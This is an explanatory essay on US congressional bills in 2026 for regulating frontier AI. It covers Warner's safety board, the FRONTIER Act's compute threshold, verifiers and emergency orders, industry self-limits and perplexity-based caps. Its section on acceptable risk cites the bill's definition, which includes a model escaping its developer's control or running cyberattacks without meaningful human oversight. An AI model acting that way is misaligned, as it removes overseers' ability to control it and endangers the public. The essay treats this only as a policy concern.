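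## The safety board and other regulators proposed in the US Congress in 2026

At the start of 2026, no federal statute required an agency to set or revise a threshold for advanced AI. Members of Congress proposed several ways to change that. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a board that could write binding safety standards. A bipartisan House bill would have let an official raise a compute threshold but never lower it. The White House and the AI companies preferred an agreement that leaves each developer responsible for the safety of its own models. By early December, Congress had enacted none of the bills.

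### Warner's board and Cruz's objection

Warner introduced an earlier bill in July. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a research agency in the Commerce Department. Developers would have had to register their frontier models and hand them to the National Security Agency, which collects electronic intelligence, at least 21 days before release. The fine for not complying would have been at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available.

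The July bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) defined a frontier model by what it can do instead of by compute, as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit high levels of performance" at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy, or public health or safety. This definition would not go out of date as training becomes more efficient. But it doesn't specify how high the performance must be or how much modification counts, so whoever applied it would in effect set the threshold.

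In September Warner tried again with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would have created an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Developers would have had to write safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would have had 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security. Warner's board would have written the rules itself, whereas the one California's governor rejected in 2024 could only have approved or refused an agency's figures.

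On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual vote but fails if any senator objects. He said he had made the bill "as pared down as possible" and had not met a senator of either party who thought Congress could wait. He argued that Congress's work on jobs, liability and national security might come to nothing if it didn't get safety right. Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, doubted that companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share price.

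Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standards to deal with the growing number of different state laws, and said Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner". He was working with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on a separate bill about catastrophic risks.

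Cruz had a point about procedure. Unanimous consent would have created a powerful regulator without a recorded vote, which is a weak mandate for unelected officials whose standards could determine which companies can afford to release a model. A bill cut down for speed also tends to leave more of the difficult choices to the regulator. But Cruz's alternative was not ready. Everett and Gold (2026) reported the same day, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that negotiations had stalled and that senators might not introduce a joint bill before the November election. Those talks were also private and limited to a few senators, so they would not obviously make the legislative process more open.

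His worry about the board's power is partly a worry about the president's power, since the president could almost certainly dismiss the board's members. Giving the board less discretion would limit what any president could do through it, but would also make it less able to respond when the technology changes.

### A threshold that can only rise

The most detailed bill was the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It had two more sponsors from each party (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)) and came out of a broader, 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released in June.

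Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer's duties then depend on its finances over the previous three years:

| Developer of a frontier model | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
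| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its precautions are adequate |

The spending test adopts only part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to cover companies instead of models. Even a very large developer has these duties only for models above the compute threshold, so a small, efficient model from the richest laboratory could be exempt. The revenue test, set at $50 million over three years, leaves a gap for well-funded startups, though the gap is much smaller than the one in California's SB 53.

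A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce without a Senate vote, would keep the thresholds current. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds and publish a decision, with reasons, on whether to raise them. The bill gives no power to lower them. The sponsors evidently intended this, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan also mentions only increases.

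When using this power, the Under Secretary must choose the threshold that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out those that don't, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. That is a clearer goal than the EU gave its Commission, but the power is too limited to fully achieve it. The Under Secretary might conclude that an efficient model below the threshold was as dangerous as models above it, and still have no power to cover it.

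There are good reasons to let the threshold only rise. Imposing legal duties on more companies is a bigger step than removing them, and Congress may reasonably want to take that step itself. Startups could also plan without fearing that a regulator would suddenly lower the threshold to cover them. Britain's embryo law does the opposite and makes it easy only to tighten the rules. The FRONTIER Act's one-way threshold protects developers' freedom, and the public loses some protection every year that Congress doesn't act.

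The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The summary names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still protect children, regulate the people who use AI and set rules for their own purchases, and their attorneys general could sue developers that broke the federal law. But California probably could not enforce a law like its new AB 1. The June draft limited this restriction to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the July bill has no time limit.

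Congress could fix much of this with a small amendment that borrows the reporting duty from California's July 2025 draft of SB 53. The Under Secretary would have to determine every two years whether the threshold should be lowered and send Congress a proposed figure. Congress would still make the decision, but doing nothing would mean ignoring a public warning.

### From a vote in Congress to a free hand

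Other bills put the power to redefine a covered model in different hands.

| Bill | Which models it covers | Who could change the coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | The Energy Secretary proposes a new definition, and Congress must approve it |
| FRONTIER Act | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for richer developers | The Under Secretary can raise the figures; only Congress can lower them |
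| AI Incident Reporting Act | Those above capability or other thresholds set by regulation | The Commerce Secretary |

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the first of these bills in September 2025, according to the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Developers would have to join a federal testing programme and, on request, hand over code, training data and the models themselves. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that a new definition would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Like a bill, such a resolution needs the approval of both houses and normally the president's signature. The Energy Secretary would contribute useful technical work, but the threshold could change only as quickly as Congress was willing to vote.

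At the other extreme, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would have the Commerce Secretary establish "capability or other thresholds" for models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and designate those models' developers. The Secretary could therefore change what is measured as well as the cutoff, for instance if training compute stopped being informative. That is a lot of discretion, but the bill is mainly about reporting. If the Secretary designated a company by mistake, it would have to file unnecessary reports, and a later correction would undo most of the harm.

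ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, has proposed delegating the most power, to a board that would set the thresholds above which a developer needs a licence. A mistake by the board could keep a company out of the market or let a dangerous project go ahead. The case for speed is strongest here, because an efficient model that the threshold missed would escape licensing before anyone had tested it. The case for control by elected politicians is also strongest here. Congress would need to say which dangers justify refusing a licence and how much risk is tolerable. Otherwise the board would make the choices between safety and economic benefit that Majone and Tucker thought an independent body should avoid.

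### How much danger the benefits can justify

The FRONTIER Act does say how much risk is acceptable, though in words instead of a number. A catastrophic risk, in the bill, is a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute in one of several ways, such as by helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Precautions are adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh this risk, considering the probability and size of both. The simplest reading is:

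anticipated benefits > probability of catastrophe × size of the loss

Suppose a model will probably bring benefits worth $50 billion but could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. On this reading, any chance of disaster below 5 percent would be acceptable. Few people would accept those odds from a nuclear power station. A verifier could argue that a catastrophe deserves more weight than its cost multiplied by its probability, but the definition doesn't require this. The definition also doesn't distinguish between benefits to the company's customers and harm to people who never used the model, so a large private gain could justify a smaller public loss.

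Private organisations would apply this test to the very large developers. The Under Secretary would license these "independent verification organisations" and set rules on their funding and conflicts of interest. Each developer would choose and hire one, which would report at least every six months. Companies would have to publish the reports with sensitive passages removed.

Outside verification is better than a company's own assurance, and verifiers could react to a new danger much faster than an agency could through rulemaking. A supplementary report would be due within seven days of a verifier deciding that its earlier approval no longer held. But the company would choose its own verifier, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. The bill tries to counter this by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models prove unsafe, unless the verifier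 had given adequate warning. The Government Accountability Office would also report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

Victims could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. This protection might persuade firms to take on a risky job, but it would remove one of the usual reasons to audit carefully. The public would have to rely on the Under Secretary, who would depend on the same verifiers for much of the evidence.

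### Who can stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover training and use inside the company as well as public release. A verifier that discovered such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need that official's agreement.

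The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which doesn't require a full finding. The longest version of the procedure would run roughly as follows:

| Days after the order | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The order takes effect when the company receives it |
| 3 | Deadline for sending it to committees in Congress |
| 10 | Last day for the company to request a hearing |
| 40 | Latest decision, if the company waited until day 10 |
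| 45 | The order expires unless the Secretary has issued a final one |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 expires unless the Secretary makes a new finding |

The company would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order, unless the danger was too urgent. The Secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing, but could also choose who conducted it. No court could intervene before a final order, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let a provisional order expire, the company could therefore lose up to 45 days of sales without a judge ever ruling on the evidence. The Secretary could not then repeat the order without materially different facts.

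These time limits are a good safeguard, because an emergency measure that expires unless someone justifies it again is much less likely than a permanent ban to stay in force through neglect. But companies that defied an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, so the Secretary could put severe pressure on a company in the weeks before it reached a court.

Trahan had reason to worry about that kind of discretion, because in June the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) quotes her complaint that officials were deciding "company by company" who could use the newest model: "No law. No process. No oversight." The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic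 risk. The president could still use other laws on other grounds, so the effect of this limit would depend heavily on the reason the government gave.

The emergency procedure also depends on the compute threshold, because it applies only to frontier models. The Secretary could not use it against an equally dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to spare smaller companies paperwork, the government would also lose its emergency power over their models. Congress could easily avoid this by letting emergency orders cover any model that met the definition of catastrophic risk, regardless of training compute.

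On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Outside evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

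Going to court first would protect companies from an official who wanted to punish or favour one of them. American judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so it need not be slow. The burden of proof is a bigger obstacle for the government than delay. Under the FRONTIER Act, a judge could cancel a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, so officials would get the benefit of the doubt on many questions. Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade the judge that the danger was real and imminent, probably before it had caused any harm. The regulators who designated MetLife lost in court on a similar point.

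A combination would be better than either. The Secretary could act at once but would have to go before a judge within about a week, and the judge could keep a restriction in place while both sides gathered evidence. This would meet Cruz's demand for independent judges without making the government wait for proof of a catastrophe.

### Limits that companies set for themselves

On 29 September, while Warner was asking the Senate for a regulator, President Trump was having lunch with technology executives at the White House. Later that day, he and the executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It made every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", listed specific steps and left open whether those steps should become law "over time". Asked why companies should regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Mike Johnson,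 the Speaker of the House, praised the industry's principles and promised "steady hands", but did not promise legislation.

Two weeks earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) had asked Senate leaders for the opposite in a letter also signed by Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The signatories argued that government must set binding standards because, when transparency is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose. They also wanted mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

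In November OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a more demanding kind of self-regulation. Laboratories would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a developer would have to show it has adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

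Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, based on the probabilities it gave to the words that came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model did about as well as guessing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better.

One clear advantage of a perplexity limit over a training compute limit is that it would not need constant revision as training methods improve. If a developer finds a way to reach the same perplexity with less compute, the limit would still apply to the more efficient model. But predicting text is only one ability, and perplexity is weak evidence of whether a model can plan a cyberattack or design a pathogen.

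On 4 December Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This can make a model far more useful without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

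The arithmetic shows how easily a score can mislead. Developers usually calculate perplexity per token, and they choose how to divide text into tokens. Suppose two models give a passage exactly the same overall probability, but one divides it into 20 tokens and the other into 10. If the first model's perplexity is 5, the second's is 25:

5^20 = 25^10

The two models predict the passage equally well, but the second looks much weaker. A company near an agreed limit could therefore use longer tokens to make its model appear further from the limit. Scoring per character would prevent this trick. The companies would still have to agree on the test passages and keep them out of the training data, and someone would have to check that a developer had submitted its best model.

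An agreement among companies would do poorly on Bovens's three conditions for accountability. The companies would hold most of the information. They might debate the evidence with one another, but the public would have no right to an explanation. Judgment would be the weakest of the three, because competitors would decide whether a rival's safeguards were adequate, and each would have reason to delay the others or to be lenient in the hope of lenient treatment later. A joint limit on products might also break antitrust law. If the companies made it purely voluntary to avoid that, any of them could leave when it became expensive.

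The government could do little to enforce such promises under existing law. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives its customers about how it behaves, but the president can now dismiss the commissioners, and this president signed the accord. Shareholders can replace a company's management, but they gain from faster releases and would suffer only part of the harm from a disaster, while the people most exposed to that harm would have no role in enforcement.

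Company limits would be more credible if a law enforced them. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities and to follow their own frameworks. If developers wrote their agreed limits into those frameworks, the Attorney General could seek penalties of up to $1 million for each day that a developer broke them. Developers could still rewrite the limits, because the bill lets them change their frameworks and publish the justification up to 30 days later. The Under Secretary could restrict such changes by setting minimum requirements. The people who understand the models best would then propose the limits, and the government would have the final say.

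### The next Congress

Congress was interested in regulating AI but did not pass these bills. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators had drafted a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. The bipartisan talks stalled two weeks later.

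After Cruz's objection, Warner promised to keep pushing, though he expected Congress to stay away until after the election on 3 November (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Schatz wanted the Senate to take up the subject between the election and the start of the new Congress. Any bill that hasn't passed by early January expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

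Control of Congress changes that month. In October, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) described industry leaders preparing for a Democratic majority. The majority in each chamber chooses the committee chairs and largely decides which bills get a vote, so Democrats could give a proposal like Warner's the hearings it never had. That same October, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). A Democratic majority might also be less willing to override state laws, and Cruz had made overriding them one of his conditions for federal standards.

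New chairs could not pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so a regulator would probably need Republican support. Some Republicans have shown support, as Hawley called in September for mandatory testing before release and the FRONTIER Act has three Republican sponsors. Trump would also have to sign the bill, or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto. He could then appoint the Secretary who chooses the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary, and could dismiss members of a board like Warner's. Democrats who write the next bill therefore have a strong reason to put more of the goal and the limits into the statute, even if they trust experts more than Congress to keep a numerical threshold up to date.
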